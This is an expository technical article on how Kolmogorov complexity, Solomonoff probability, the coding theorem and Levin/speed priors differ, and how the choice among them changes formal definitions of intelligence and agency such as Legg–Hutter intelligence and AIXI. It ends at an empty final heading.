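# How the choice of complexity measure changes formal definitions of intelligence and agency

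## The building blocks of formal definitions of intelligence

Formal definitions of intelligence and agency specify mathematically what makes a system intelligent or goal-directed. Many rely on a notion of simplicity. In one well-known definition, an agent is more intelligent the better it performs across many environments, with simple environments weighted more heavily than complex ones. In another, a system is an agent if a simple goal explains its behaviour better than a simple mechanism does.

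"Simple" has several exact meanings. An object may be simple because one short computer program produces it, because many programs produce it, or because some short program produces it quickly. These meanings often agree, but not always. For any definition that relies on simplicity, we therefore need to ask which measure it uses, and whether another measure would change which systems count as intelligent, or as agents at all.

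The measures come from algorithmic information theory, a field that Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin founded independently in the 1960s.

### Programs and Kolmogorov complexity

In this theory, a program is a finite string of bits that makes a computer print something. The computer is idealised, with unlimited memory, and universal, meaning that it can simulate any other computer if given a suitable program. LISP or Java with unlimited memory would work equally well. The reference machine is the universal computer or language one picks for measuring program lengths.

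Most of the theory uses self-delimiting, or prefix-free, programs. No such program is the beginning of another, so the machine can read its input one bit at a time and stop at the right place without an end marker. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) describes a crude way to give any string this property by writing a 1 for each bit of the string, then a 0, then the string itself. This turns 010 into 1110010, which more than doubles its length. Encoding the string's length this way instead, followed by the string itself, reduces the overhead to roughly 2 log n bits for a string of n bits.

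The restriction that no program begins another lets us convert program lengths into probabilities. If a fair coin toss determines each bit of the input, the chance that the input begins with a particular program of ℓ bits is 2^−ℓ. The input can't begin with two different programs, because one would then begin the other, so the probabilities of all programs add up to at most one.

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces x on the reference machine U:

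K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x }

Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Universal Intelligence* that a string of a trillion zeros has a very low K, because a short program can loop a trillion times and print a 0 on each pass. The first n bits of π need only a fixed program plus the number n, which takes about log n bits to write down. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. Among all strings of a given length, fewer than one in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string.

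K does not depend on how long the program runs. Kolmogorov (1968), in *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information*, called this the one important disadvantage of his proposal, since some objects have very short programs that would need "a thoroughly unreal duration" to finish. Levin complexity and the speed priors fix this by penalizing running time.

### Counting every program

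K depends on the shortest program alone. Solomonoff probability takes in all of them. It is the chance that a program of random bits produces x, so every program for x contributes according to its length:

P(x) = the sum of 2^−ℓ(p) over all programs p with U(p) = x

In *Algorithmic information theory*, Hutter (2007) distinguishes two versions. In one, the machine must print exactly x and halt, which suits finished objects such as numbers. In the other, the output need only begin with x, which suits predicting a sequence that is still growing. The negative base-2 logarithm of the probability is a complexity in bits, comparable with K, and can be called "probability-based complexity".

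Nate Soares (2022), in *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead*, argues for this measure under the name alt-complexity. His motivating case is a program that draws a three-dimensional scene. The programmer has to choose which point is the origin and which way the axes run, and these choices lengthen the code. But for every choice there is a program of similar length that draws the same scene, so Soares thinks the choices should not count as complexity. On his measure two 17-bit programs are worth exactly one 16-bit program. (The idea was not new, as a commenter with training in the field pointed out.)

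The two measures can disagree even in a small example. Suppose a machine has exactly one program that produces object A, 0000, and exactly three that produce object B: 00010, 00011 and 00100. A's program runs for 1,024 steps, and each of B's runs for 2.

| | Object A | Object B |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | one of 4 bits | three of 5 bits |
| Running time | 1,024 steps | 2 steps each |
| Kolmogorov complexity | 4 bits | 5 bits |
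| Solomonoff probability | 1/16 | 3/32 |
| Probability-based complexity | 4 bits | about 3.4 bits |

A is simpler by K because its shortest program is 4 bits long and B's is 5. B is simpler by Solomonoff probability because its three 5-bit programs add up to 3/32, while A's one 4-bit program gives 2/32. The program lengths come from an example by Soares, in which the 4-bit program predicts that the next bit is 0 and the three 5-bit programs predict that it is 1. The running times are not part of Soares's example, and they affect neither measure.

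This is a toy example, and the disagreement is only a bit or two. For finite strings, Levin's coding theorem bounds the gap between K and probability-based complexity by a constant that doesn't depend on the string's length, and a difference of a bit or two easily falls within such a constant. How much the example matters therefore depends on when constants can be ignored.

### What a constant excuses

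The same issue arises for K on its own, because K depends on the reference machine. The invariance theorem limits that dependence. For any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

The proof uses a LISP program that runs Java programs. Putting this interpreter in front of the shortest Java program for x gives a LISP program for x. So K measured in LISP exceeds K measured in Java by at most the length of the interpreter, which does not depend on x. A Java program that runs LISP programs gives the corresponding bound in the other direction. The same argument applies to the Solomonoff probability of a string. Translation lengthens every program by the same c bits, so it lowers the probability by at most a factor of 2^c.

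The choice of machine matters little for large objects. Kolmogorov expected reasonable machines to disagree by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, which would make the complexity of *War and Peace* practically a definite number. Claims about growth also hold on every machine. For example, the complexity of the first n bits of π grows no faster than log n, and that of n coin tosses grows like n. Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that when Solomonoff's method is used to predict a computable sequence, the number of errors is bounded by a multiple of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity, so changing the machine adds only a fixed number of errors.

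Small objects have no such protection. Grünwald and Vitányi call a statement of the form K(a) = b "not very meaningful", and Kolmogorov thought it meaningless to ask how much information the string 0110 conveys about the string 1100. The same problem affects objects A and B. A new machine could print B if its input begins with 1 and run the rest of the input on the old machine if it begins with 0. This machine is also universal, and it raises no object's complexity by more than one bit. But K(B) is now 1 and K(A) is 5, which reverses their ranking by K.

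Constants also matter more when a definition turns complexity into a weight, because they then appear in an exponent. In a note added after commenters told him about the coding theorem, Soares pointed out that even if the constant were only 10 bits, a large cluster of long programs could still carry up to 1,024 (2^10) times the weight of the single shortest one.

For some quantities, no constant bounds the effect of changing the machine. Leon Lang (2025), in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, considers the probability that random bits describe a particular hypothesis, meaning a whole rule for generating sequences rather than one finite string. He argues, crediting Cole Wyeth, that changing the machine can alter this probability by more than any constant factor. A prior that gives each hypothesis the weight 2^−K does stay within a constant factor, so for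 hypotheses the invariance theorem holds when only the shortest program counts, but not when all programs do.

The choice of universal machine matters more for agents than for predictors. Leike and Hutter studied AIXI, an idealised agent that holds Solomonoff-style beliefs about its surroundings and picks the actions with the highest expected reward, and showed that no invariance theorem holds for it. One of their constructions is a machine that treats the first m bits of every program as a mask, and reverses the agent's action at step t if bit t of the mask is 1. Since the mask is random, the agent's actions don't affect what happens in the first m steps. An agent that lives for m steps then has no reason to prefer any action to any other. Yet the translator that runs ordinary programs on this machine is just a string of m zeros.

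Leike and Hutter call their machine unnatural because it has no programs of m bits or fewer, but nobody has a satisfactory account of what a natural machine would be. They report that Markus Müller tried to define one by how easily universal machines can simulate each other, but failed because the distribution he was looking for does not exist. One can require a short translator to and from some trusted machine, but that leaves open which machine to trust.

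### Policies, environments, priors and goals

Legg and Hutter model an agent and its surroundings as two systems that take turns sending signals. The agent sends actions, and the surroundings send back observations, each with a numerical reward. The history is the record of everything sent so far. A policy is a rule that takes any history and gives the agent's next action, or a probability for each possible action. An environment is a rule that takes any history and gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.

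The Two Coins Game is a worked example of an environment and a policy. The agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, a guess of one head wins half the time, and a guess of none or two wins a quarter of the time. Those probabilities are the environment. "Always guess one" is the best policy for fair coins. A longer program could count past heads and adjust its guesses, which would help if the coins turned out to be biased.

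A computable rule can be written as a program, so it has a Kolmogorov complexity (K), just as a string does. Legg and Hutter measure an environment's complexity by numbering all computable environments in a list and taking the K of that environment's number.

A prior is a probability distribution over hypotheses before any data come in. *Machine Super Intelligence* (Legg, 2008) gives the example of a coin that may be fair, two-headed or two-tailed. An observer who starts with a probability of 1/3 for each and sees four heads in a row would, by Bayes' rule, then assign 1/17 to the fair coin and 16/17 to the two-headed one. An observer who started with 98 per cent on the fair coin and 1 per cent on each of the others would assign only about 14 per cent to the two-headed coin after the same four tosses. More tosses would bring the two observers' probabilities closer together, but an agent often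 has to act early.

A utility function represents a goal by assigning a real number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026), for instance, an outcome is one complete setting of the variables in a causal model. Legg and Hutter use no separate utility function. Instead, the rule that produces the rewards defines the goal. This rule is part of the environment, so a complicated goal makes the environment complicated too.

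### Four places for a complexity measure

A formal definition of intelligence can use a complexity measure to weight environments, to set the agent's prior, or to penalize complex policies or goals.

The best-known building block is the weight on environments in what is now usually called Legg–Hutter intelligence, which multiplies a policy's expected reward in each computable environment by 2^−K, where K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, and sums the results. Suppose one policy earns the full reward of 1 in environment A and nothing in environment B, a second policy does the reverse, and the two do equally well everywhere else. If the weights from K are 1/16 for A and 1/32 for B, the first policy is more intelligent, but if Solomonoff probability gives weights of 1/16 and 3/32, the second is. We can't expect such differences to cancel out over the whole sum. *Intelligence via ultrafilters*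 (2019) points out that almost all environments have a K above 100, yet performance in those at or below 100 almost completely determines the score. A constant of a hundred bits can completely reorder the weights in that range.

The agent's own prior may use the same formula as the weight on environments, but the prior changes what the agent does, while the weight changes the score an outside judge gives a fixed policy. If hypotheses A and B both fit everything an agent has seen so far, an agent with a prior of 2^−K favours A by two to one. An agent that counts all programs favours B by three to two, so it may act differently.

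Complexity can also be measured on policies, to capture how complicated a policy must be to achieve some result. Legg and Hutter considered this idea, under which a problem is difficult if its simplest good solution is complex. A complex environment can be easy in this sense. They describe one that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so a policy of doing nothing is already optimal. They chose to weight environments by complexity rather than difficulty, because they argued that an intelligent agent applies Occam's razor to hypotheses about its surroundings, not to solutions. Other definitions make difficulty central and count an agent as intelligent if only complicated policies can match it. However, low policy complexity alone is not a sign of agency, since a policy that always takes the same action is about as simple as a policy can be.

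A penalty on complex goals keeps agency from becoming trivial. Without one, a stone would count as a perfect agent, because some utility function gives 1 to exactly what the stone did and 0 to everything else. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two explanations of a system's behaviour, one as an agent with a goal and one as a device with a mechanism. A goal u whose program has ℓ(u) bits can receive the weight 2^−ℓ(u). The paper notes that this penalty has to be set with the penalty on mechanisms in mind. If devices are penalised for their running time but agents are not penalised for planning, everything may look like an agent. The paper suggests doubling the penalty on goals by using a weight of 2^−2ℓ(u), which cuts the weight of a 10-bit goal from about one in a thousand to about one in a million.

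## Where the coding theorem holds and where it fails

The weights and penalties above mostly depend on the length of a single program. Counting every program instead would change little if an object with many long programs always had a short one too. Leonid Levin proved in 1974 that finite strings have this property. His coding theorem states that there is a constant c such that, for every finite string x,

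−log P(x) ≤ K(x) ≤ −log P(x) + c

Here log is base 2, and P(x) is the Solomonoff probability of x, counting only programs that halt. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000) also cites independent work by Gregory Chaitin.

The coding theorem is proved for finite strings, but the environments, policies and goals in definitions of intelligence are rules that cover infinitely many histories. For such rules, the theorem either fails or has no known proof.

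### Why many long programs imply a short one

The lower bound is immediate because the shortest program for x contributes 2^−K(x) to P(x). So P(x) is at least 2^−K(x), and −log P(x) is at most K(x).

For the upper bound, we have to turn a high probability into a short program:

1. Run all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, so that no endless program holds up the others. Whenever a program of ℓ bits halts and prints x, add 2^−ℓ to a running estimate of P(x). The estimate never falls, and it approaches P(x) from below.
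2. Whenever the estimate for x first reaches a power of two, 2^−k, give x a new codeword of k + 1 bits. If the estimate jumps past several powers at once, use only the largest.
3. Choose the codewords so that none is the beginning of another.
4. Build a decoder that reads a codeword, repeats the whole procedure until it gives out that codeword, and prints the string that received it.

The third step works only if the codewords don't run out. A codeword of j bits rules out every longer codeword that begins with it, so it uses up a fraction 2^−j of the supply. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) presents the supply as a binary tree, in which assigning a node removes everything below it. Suppose 2^−k is the largest power of two that the estimate for x reaches. The codewords for x then use up at most 2^−(k+1) + 2^−(k+2) + …, which equals 2^−k and is at most P(x). The probabilities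 of all strings add up to at most one, so the supply is large enough.

The procedure picks each codeword before the later lengths are known, so it must also avoid cutting the supply into useless fragments. It can do this by always cutting the next codeword from the smallest free block that is large enough.

The string x has a codeword of at most −log P(x) + 2 bits. Putting the decoder in front of that codeword gives a program for x on the reference machine. The decoder is the same for every string, so its length is part of the constant c.

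For example, suppose 2^500 different programs of 1,000 bits each print x. Together they give x a probability of at least 2^−500, so x receives a codeword of 501 bits or fewer. A decoder combined with this codeword forms a program for x that, not counting the decoder, is about half as long as each of the original programs. It searches through all programs and prints the string that enough of them print, rather than singling out one of the long programs. This search is extremely slow, so the theorem needs to be reconsidered for complexity measures that count running time.

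The same proof works for any probabilities P that a program can approximate from below, as long as they add up to at most one. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) uses this general form, in which the constant is K(P) + O(1). K(P) is the length of the shortest such program, and O(1) is a quantity that stays below some fixed bound. The constant includes K(P) because the decoder has to contain the program for P.

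### Programs that do not mark their own end

Plain complexity, C(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x on a machine where a special symbol marks the end of the input. Plain programs can be shorter than self-delimiting ones because they don't have to encode where they end.

The upper bound still holds with C(x) in place of K(x), because C(x) exceeds K(x) by at most a constant. The easy lower bound fails because it relied on every ℓ-bit program having probability 2^−ℓ under coin tossing. There are 2^ℓ possible plain programs of length ℓ, so the programs of any single length would use up the total probability of 1.

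Prefixing the shortest plain program for x with its length makes it self-delimiting and adds about 2 log C(x) bits. So −log P(x) can exceed C(x) by at most about 2 log C(x). For a string with a plain complexity of a million bits, this bound is about 40 bits. That is small relative to a million, but the bound grows without limit as strings become more complex.

### Sequences that keep growing

Predictors and agents receive sequences of data that have no last entry. For these sequences, the theory uses a monotone machine, which may print forever but never erases anything. Let M(x) be the probability that the output of a random program begins with x, and let Km(x) be the length of the shortest program whose output begins with x. In 1983, Péter Gács refuted Levin's conjecture that −log M(x) and Km(x) differ by at most a constant.

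In this setting we no longer have enough codewords to give each string its own. A program that prints 0110 adds to the estimates for 0, 01, 011 and 0110, and to those for all longer beginnings of its output if it continues, so the estimates over all strings can add up to far more than one. Letting the codeword for 01 go on to print 011 would save codewords, but we would have to choose that continuation while the estimates are still rising, and programs that halt or print later may give 010 the higher estimate.

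We can still bound the gap by looking at one length at a time. No string of n bits is the beginning of another string of n bits, so M adds up to at most one over all strings of that length. The general form of the theorem then applies, with a decoder that also has to know n:

Km(x) ≤ −log M(x) + K(n) + O(1)

K(n) is never much more than log n, so the gap grows at most about logarithmically with the length of the string. Marcus Hutter's *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2006) gives another bound, 2 log Km(x) plus a constant, which is tighter for long but simple strings. If a 100-bit program prints an infinite sequence, Km is at most 100 bits for any prefix of that sequence, so the gap stays below about 13 bits plus the constant however long the prefix is.

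In the other direction, Gács showed that the gap exceeds any given constant for infinitely many strings. His guaranteed gap for binary strings grows extremely slowly, and Adam Day later raised it to the order of log log n. For a million-bit string, log log n is about 4 and log n, the order of the upper bound, is about 20, so even the upper bound is modest.

The gap may never show up in ordinary data. Hutter cites a result of Levin's that if a sequence is random with respect to some computable probability distribution, the gap along it stays below a constant that depends on the sequence. Typical tosses of a coin with a computable bias produce such a sequence.

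Even if 2^−Km(x) is within a constant factor of M(x), the shortest program may not predict about as well as the full mixture of programs, because a prediction is a ratio. Under the mixture, the probability that a 1 follows x is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x with a 1 added. A predictor based on shortest programs would use 2^−Km(x1)/2^−Km(x) instead, and a constant factor in either term can change the ratio considerably.

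The new ratios are not proper probabilities. Suppose the shortest program for x prints a 0 next. The ratio for 0 is then 1 and the ratio for 1 is still positive, so their sum is more than 1. Hutter shows in an earlier paper, *Sequence Prediction based on Monotone Complexity* (2003), that this usually happens for a computable sequence. If a 100-bit program prints the whole sequence, the ratios add up to more than 1 on all but at most 100 steps.

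The shortest-program predictor still learns quickly on such a sequence. It gives the true next bit a value below 1 only when Km rises, and Km rises in whole bits. A rise of d bits produces an error of 1 − 2^−d, which is at most d/2. The errors therefore add up to at most half the length of the program that generates the sequence, or 50 for a 100-bit program.

In the 2006 paper, Hutter found that this predictor's predictions need not converge to the true probabilities when the data are random, whereas the mixture's predictions do. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time. The predictor's ratios are always powers of two, such as 1, 1/2 or 1/4. Rescaling the two ratios to add up to 1 gives values such as 1/2, 2/3 and 4/5, so the predictions still cannot converge to 0.6. Two measures can therefore agree closely on complexity and still give different predictions.

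### Sets that a program never finishes listing

If a program lists a finite set and then halts, its output is a finite string and the coding theorem applies. But a program may also list elements without ever marking the list as complete. If such a program has printed 2 and 4 so far, it might be listing {2, 4}, {2, 4, 6} or all the even numbers.

This breaks the first step of the proof, because estimates can now fall. A program that has printed 2 and 4 counts toward the estimate for {2, 4}, but its contribution must be subtracted if it later prints 6. By then the procedure may have assigned {2, 4} a codeword that the lower estimate does not justify.

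Some relation between probability and program length does survive. In 1956, de Leeuw, Moore, Shannon and Shapiro proved that if random programs list a set with positive probability, then some particular program lists it too. Robert Solovay bounded the length of that program in 1977. Write H(A) for minus the logarithm of the probability that a random program lists exactly the set A, and I(A) for the length of the shortest program that lists it. Solovay's bound is

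I(A) ≤ 3H(A) + 2 log H(A) + c

In *Kolmogorov complexity of enumerating finite sets* (2007), Nikolai Vereshchagin reduced the factor of 3 in Solovay's bound to 2 for finite sets. For a finite set with a probability of 2^−100, Solovay's bound is about 313 bits and Vereshchagin's is about 213, both plus a constant. A string with the same probability needs only 100 bits plus a constant.

The extra bits are needed because sets can grow while the procedure runs. At most 2^k strings can have a probability of 2^−k or more, so about k bits are enough to identify one. For sets, Vereshchagin's algorithm maintains candidate lists so that every finite set with a high enough current estimate matches one. It can add elements to a list but not remove them. A list that has grown beyond {2, 4} can't match {2, 4} again, so the algorithm needs many spares. It uses about 2^(2k) lists, and identifying one takes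 about 2k bits. Writing down k itself adds the logarithmic term. For infinite sets, Solovay's method needed roughly k further bits to determine when the estimates had become reliable.

*Enumerating Complexity Revisited* (Shekhovtsov, Vereshchagin and Zakharov, 2023; last revised November 2026) shows how to avoid those further bits, so the constant 2 holds for all sets, finite or infinite. The best possible constant lies between 1 and 2. If it is 1, random programs have only a logarithmic advantage over the shortest program.

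The question reduces to a game between two players, Alice and Bob. Bob has a mass of ants, which represent random programs, and Alice has a fixed number of cats, which represent short programs. All of them start at the empty set and can move only to larger sets. Alice wins if, after each of her moves, there is a cat on every set that holds at least a fraction ε of the ants.

With fewer than 1/ε cats Alice loses at once, because Bob can spread the ants over 1/ε separate sets. Exactly 1/ε cats may not be enough either, since Bob can win against four cats when ε is 1/4. Alice does have a strategy that needs about 1/ε² cats, which gives the constant 2. A computable strategy that needs only a fixed multiple of 1/ε cats would lower the constant to 1, but nobody has found one or shown that Alice needs substantially more cats. The known strategy comes from an older game for which Ageev proved that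 the square in 1/ε² is unavoidable, so any improvement has to come from outside that game.

### Functions and the dispute over Soares's measure

In *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, Grünwald and Vitányi number all programs and define the complexity of a computable function as the smallest K(i) among the numbers i whose programs compute it. This definition makes sense even if nobody can tell which programs compute the function.

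The proof of the coding theorem has to identify which object each program computes, so that the program counts toward the right estimate. When a program prints a finite string, we can read the string. But a function may have infinitely many inputs, and two programs that agree on the first billion may disagree on the next one. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide in general whether a program computes a given function, so the proof fails at its first step. Environments and policies are functions of histories, so the same problem arises for both. It also affects measures that add up all the policies that do well enough at some goal, since no general method can check which programs belong in the sum.

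This distinction settles part of an exchange that followed Soares's 2022 post, *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead*. Soares defined his measure for functions, and one of his examples is the function that sorts a list. Very different programs compute it, such as bubblesort, quicksort and mergesort, and he wanted all of them to count toward the simplicity of sorting.

Soares thought physics supports his choice. Like the program that draws a scene, a description of a physical system must include arbitrary conventions, and modern field theories add a more elaborate one called a gauge. The shortest program may therefore be long, but a huge number of equally long programs make the same predictions. Soares concluded that our universe looks simpler when we count all of them, and he took this as evidence for counting them.

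Several commenters cited the coding theorem in reply. Soares accepted the point but did not think it removed the evidence. Even with a bounded gap, one universe could get 99 per cent of its probability from a single short program, while another could get nearly all of it from a large cluster of long ones. He thought ours looked more like the second. One of these commenters then pointed out that the theorem covers only finite strings, while Soares was talking about hypotheses that generate endless data.

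The commenters were right about any finite record of observations. Every choice of gauge leads to the same record, so some single program that outputs it is at most a constant longer than the complexity Soares's measure assigns to it. That program might run physics under every gauge and report the shared result, so it need not be a tidy version of the laws of physics. But this doesn't show that the laws themselves, as functions, have nearly the same complexity on both measures, which would require a coding theorem for functions.

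Leon Lang came to a similar view in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* (November 2025). He argues that the commenters were probably wrong about Soares's measure, because the usual proof provides no way to tell which programs compute the same function. He leaves open the possibility of a different proof.

### Lang's prior over hypotheses

The hypotheses in Lang's program-counting prior are lower semicomputable semimeasures. Each assigns probabilities to the possible beginnings of a sequence, and a program can approximate these probabilities from below. They may add up to less than one, because the sequence may stop. A hypothesis ν can have a high prior either because it has one short description or because it has very many long ones.

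A random program for the universal machine consists of a description of a hypothesis followed by random bits for it to use. Lang's prior, w(ν), therefore reproduces Solomonoff's predictions exactly, in that M(x) is the sum of w(ν)·ν(x) over all hypotheses ν. The more usual weights of 2^−K, where K is the complexity of a hypothesis's number in a list, reproduce M only up to a constant factor and require a second reference machine to measure K. For these reasons, Lang finds his prior more natural and the usual one somewhat arbitrary.

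But the usual weights have three technical advantages. One is that they are lower semicomputable, while Lang's probably are not. To raise an estimate of Lang's w(ν), an algorithm would have to determine that a newly found description gives ν and not a slightly different hypothesis, and no known method does this.

The usual weights also depend less on the reference machine. If a machine requires every bit of a description to appear twice, a description of ℓ bits takes 2ℓ bits, and its weight drops from 2^−ℓ to 2^−2ℓ. A hypothesis with a prior of 2^−100 on the original machine then has a prior of at most 2^−200 on the new one. Because priors can be arbitrarily small, no constant factor covers the change for every hypothesis.

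The interpreter limits such changes for strings, but not here. Bit strings that begin with the interpreter describe the old machine as a whole, which corresponds to the hypothesis M. Since M is itself on the list of hypotheses, all the probability of these strings goes to M and none to ν.

Finally, by the general coding theorem, any other weights for the numbered hypotheses that a program can approximate from below exceed the usual weights, 2^−K, by at most a constant factor. If the true hypothesis is lower semicomputable and its probabilities add up properly, a predictor's total expected error is at most minus the logarithm of that hypothesis's weight, so other approximable weights can improve this bound by at most a constant. Lang knows of no similar result for his own prior. But that prior probably isn't approximable, so the theorem doesn't show that the usual weights are better than it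 either.

The two priors still lead to the same predictions up to a constant factor, because both add up to M or nearly so. But they differ on how likely each hypothesis is, so a definition that weights individual environments or goals has to specify which one it uses, even if a predictor does not.

Cole Wyeth has suggested a possible repair that depends on listing every hypothesis exactly once. Given such a list, one could build a universal machine that reads a compressed form of an entry's number and then runs that entry. By the coding theorem for strings, random bits would select each number with a probability close to 2^−K, so Lang's prior and the usual one would agree up to a constant factor. Lists without repetition, called Friedberg numberings, exist for computable functions that may fail to halt on some inputs, but nobody has checked whether one exists for these hypotheses. Even if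 one does, the result would hold only for a specially built machine.

### Different routes to a universal prior

Lang's comparison concerns the weights inside M. A related question is whether different ways of defining a universal prior over sequences lead to the same priors in the first place. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, compare three common definitions:

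- **Solomonoff priors** come from feeding random bits to a universal monotone machine, as in the definition of M.
- **Universal mixtures** give a positive weight to every lower semicomputable semimeasure and add up the results. A program must be able to approximate the weights from below.
- **Universally dominant priors** are lower semicomputable semimeasures that never fall too far below any other. For each rival there is a fixed fraction such that the prior gives every string at least that fraction of the rival's probability. In *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* (2005), Hutter shows that M satisfies this with a fraction of 2^−K, where K is the complexity of the rival.

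Mathematicians already knew that Solomonoff priors and universal mixtures match up to constant factors. Wood and colleagues proved that they are exactly the same class, apart from the value they give to the empty string. Any Solomonoff prior is a mixture, because each random program first selects a machine and then supplies its input. For the converse, they build a machine from a given mixture. As the estimate of a hypothesis's weight rises, they give that hypothesis more codewords, until the codewords' total probability equals the weight. Much the same technique proves the coding theorem. It works here because the construction starts from a numbered list of hypotheses and doesn't require checking whether two entries are the same.

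Choosing the weights is therefore equivalent to choosing the reference machine. If someone gives a favourite hypothesis 90 per cent of the weight, there is a universal machine on which counting programs produces exactly that mixture. So counting all programs does not by itself make a prior neutral.

The class of universally dominant priors is strictly larger than the class of Solomonoff priors. To show this, Wood and colleagues use the fact that a Solomonoff prior M always assigns some probability to the sequence stopping. If a program's output begins with a string x of length n, another program can run it until it has printed n bits and then print nothing more. The share of M(x) assigned to stopping at x is therefore at least a constant times 2^−K(n).

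Some dominant priors cannot be produced by any universal machine of the usual kind. We can construct one from any dominant prior by halving its probability for every string of two or more bits and setting the probabilities of 0 and 1 to exactly 1/2 each. The new prior is still dominant, since halving only changes the constant. But it leaves no chance that the sequence stops before its first bit, so no such machine can produce it. Solomonoff's convergence results rely only on dominance, and Wood and colleagues left open whether the extra structure of the priors these machines produce makes prediction any better.

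## Levin complexity and speed priors

The decoder in the proof of the coding theorem may run for longer than any real computer could, yet its running time affects neither K nor Solomonoff probability. Levin complexity, Kt, charges for time as well as length:

Kt(x) = min { ℓ(p) + log t(p) : U(p) = x }

Here t(p) is the number of steps that program p takes to print x, and the logarithm is base 2. One extra bit of length adds as much to the total as doubling the running time. Levin discussed the measure in 1984, in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*.

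Object B from the earlier example has three 5-bit programs that run for 2 steps each, so its Kt is 5 + 1 = 6. Object A has a single 4-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps, so its Kt is 4 + 10 = 14. A is simpler by one bit under K, but B is simpler by eight bits under Kt.

### Why time enters as a logarithm

The logarithm in Levin complexity reflects the time needed to find a program one doesn't already have. There are 2^n strings of n bits, so running each for t steps takes 2^n × t steps, and the base-2 logarithm of that is n + log t. Adding one bit to the program or doubling t therefore doubles the search time.

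Levin's universal search uses this trade by running programs in phases. In phase i, it runs every program of at most i bits, giving a program of ℓ bits 2^(i−ℓ) steps. Each phase takes roughly twice as long as the one before. In phase 6, a 5-bit program gets 2 steps, which is enough for B to appear. A's 4-bit program gets only 4 steps in that phase and doesn't get the 1,024 it needs until phase 14. Apart from rounding, the phase in which an object first appears is its Kt. Levin noted that some algorithm lists all objects with a Kt of n in time exponential in n, and that Kt is, within a constant factor, the smallest function for which this is possible.

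Prime numbers show how far Kt can exceed K. A program can find the first n-bit prime by trying every candidate in turn. It needs only a fixed procedure and the number n, so the K of that prime is at most about log n. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (Lu and Oliveira, 2022) reports that the fastest deterministic method then known for producing an n-bit prime took about 2^(n/2) steps. This gives some n-bit prime a Kt of at most about n/2 plus smaller terms, or about 500 bits for a thousand-bit prime. If some n-bit primes had a much lower Kt, universal search would produce them faster than this method.

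Lu and Oliveira contrast Kt with another time-bounded measure, K^t, which sets a time limit in advance, such as n³ steps, and uses the length of the shortest program that finishes within it. K^t excludes any program that exceeds the limit, even by one step, whereas Kt has no preset limit and instead gives slower programs a larger penalty.

Universal search can also solve problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as factoring a large number. It runs all programs side by side, gives each program of ℓ bits a fraction 2^−ℓ of the time, and checks every output. If some ℓ-bit program finds the factors in t steps, including the check, the whole search takes at most 2^ℓ × t steps, as Hutter (2002) explains in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*. The slowdown of 2^ℓ doesn't grow with the number being factored, but for a 100-bit program it is about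 10^30.

The quick check is essential because a program can print anything. Hutter points out that reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, can't be put into this form. His own algorithm runs only programs that come with a proof of correctness and a proven time bound. This reduces the slowdown to a factor of 5 but adds overheads that are exponential in the lengths of the program and its proof.

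Experience can also shorten the search. A solver that takes 100 bits to describe from scratch may take only 60 bits for an agent that has solved related problems, which makes the search 2^40 times faster. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, prove that the logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up equals the information that the training data share with the solution. If time didn't matter, this kind of learning would be unnecessary for problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, since brute force would eventually solve them. Achille and Soatto conclude that success per unit of time or computation is a better measure of intelligent behaviour than accuracy alone.

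### Schmidhuber's speed prior and a variant

Kt still depends on a single program. Jürgen Schmidhuber wanted a prior that sums over all programs but gives little weight to anything slow to compute. He introduced it in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* and devoted a 2002 paper, *The Speed Prior*, to it. He started from the postulate that the total probability of everything that takes more than t steps to compute should be inversely proportional to t. In a lecture published by Serious Science as *Speed Prior*, he compares this to the files on a computer. Most take microseconds to generate, some take seconds, and very few take days.

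The definition uses the phases of universal search without the checking, a procedure Schmidhuber calls FAST. Since each phase takes about twice as long as the last, it gets half the weight:

S(x) = the sum over phases i of 2^−i × S_i(x)

S_i(x) is the sum of 2^−ℓ(p) over all programs p whose output begins with x by the end of their allotted time in phase i.

*Algorithmic Theories of Everything* also gives a procedure for sampling from this prior. The procedure tosses a coin until it lands heads and sets a budget of 2^i steps, where i is the number of tosses. It then runs the reference machine on random bits, halving the budget each time the machine reads a bit. The probability that the output begins with x is S(x).

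In this procedure, a program's length counts against it twice. Each of its bits has to match a coin toss, and each bit also halves the time budget. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, confirm that Schmidhuber's prior, which they call S_Fast, equals the following sum up to a constant factor:

S_Fast(x) ≈ the sum of 2^−2ℓ(p) / t(p) over all programs p for x

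They propose a variant, S_Kt, that counts length only once:

S_Kt(x) = the sum of 2^−ℓ(p) / t(p) over all programs p for x

Each term is 2^−(ℓ(p) + log t(p)), where ℓ(p) is the length of program p and t(p) is its running time. Kt minimises the quantity in parentheses. The variant also satisfies Schmidhuber's postulate. If every program for a string takes more than t steps, each term in the string's sum is less than 2^−ℓ(p) / t. The weights 2^−ℓ(p) add up to at most one, so all such strings together have a probability of at most 1/t.

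### Two separate choices

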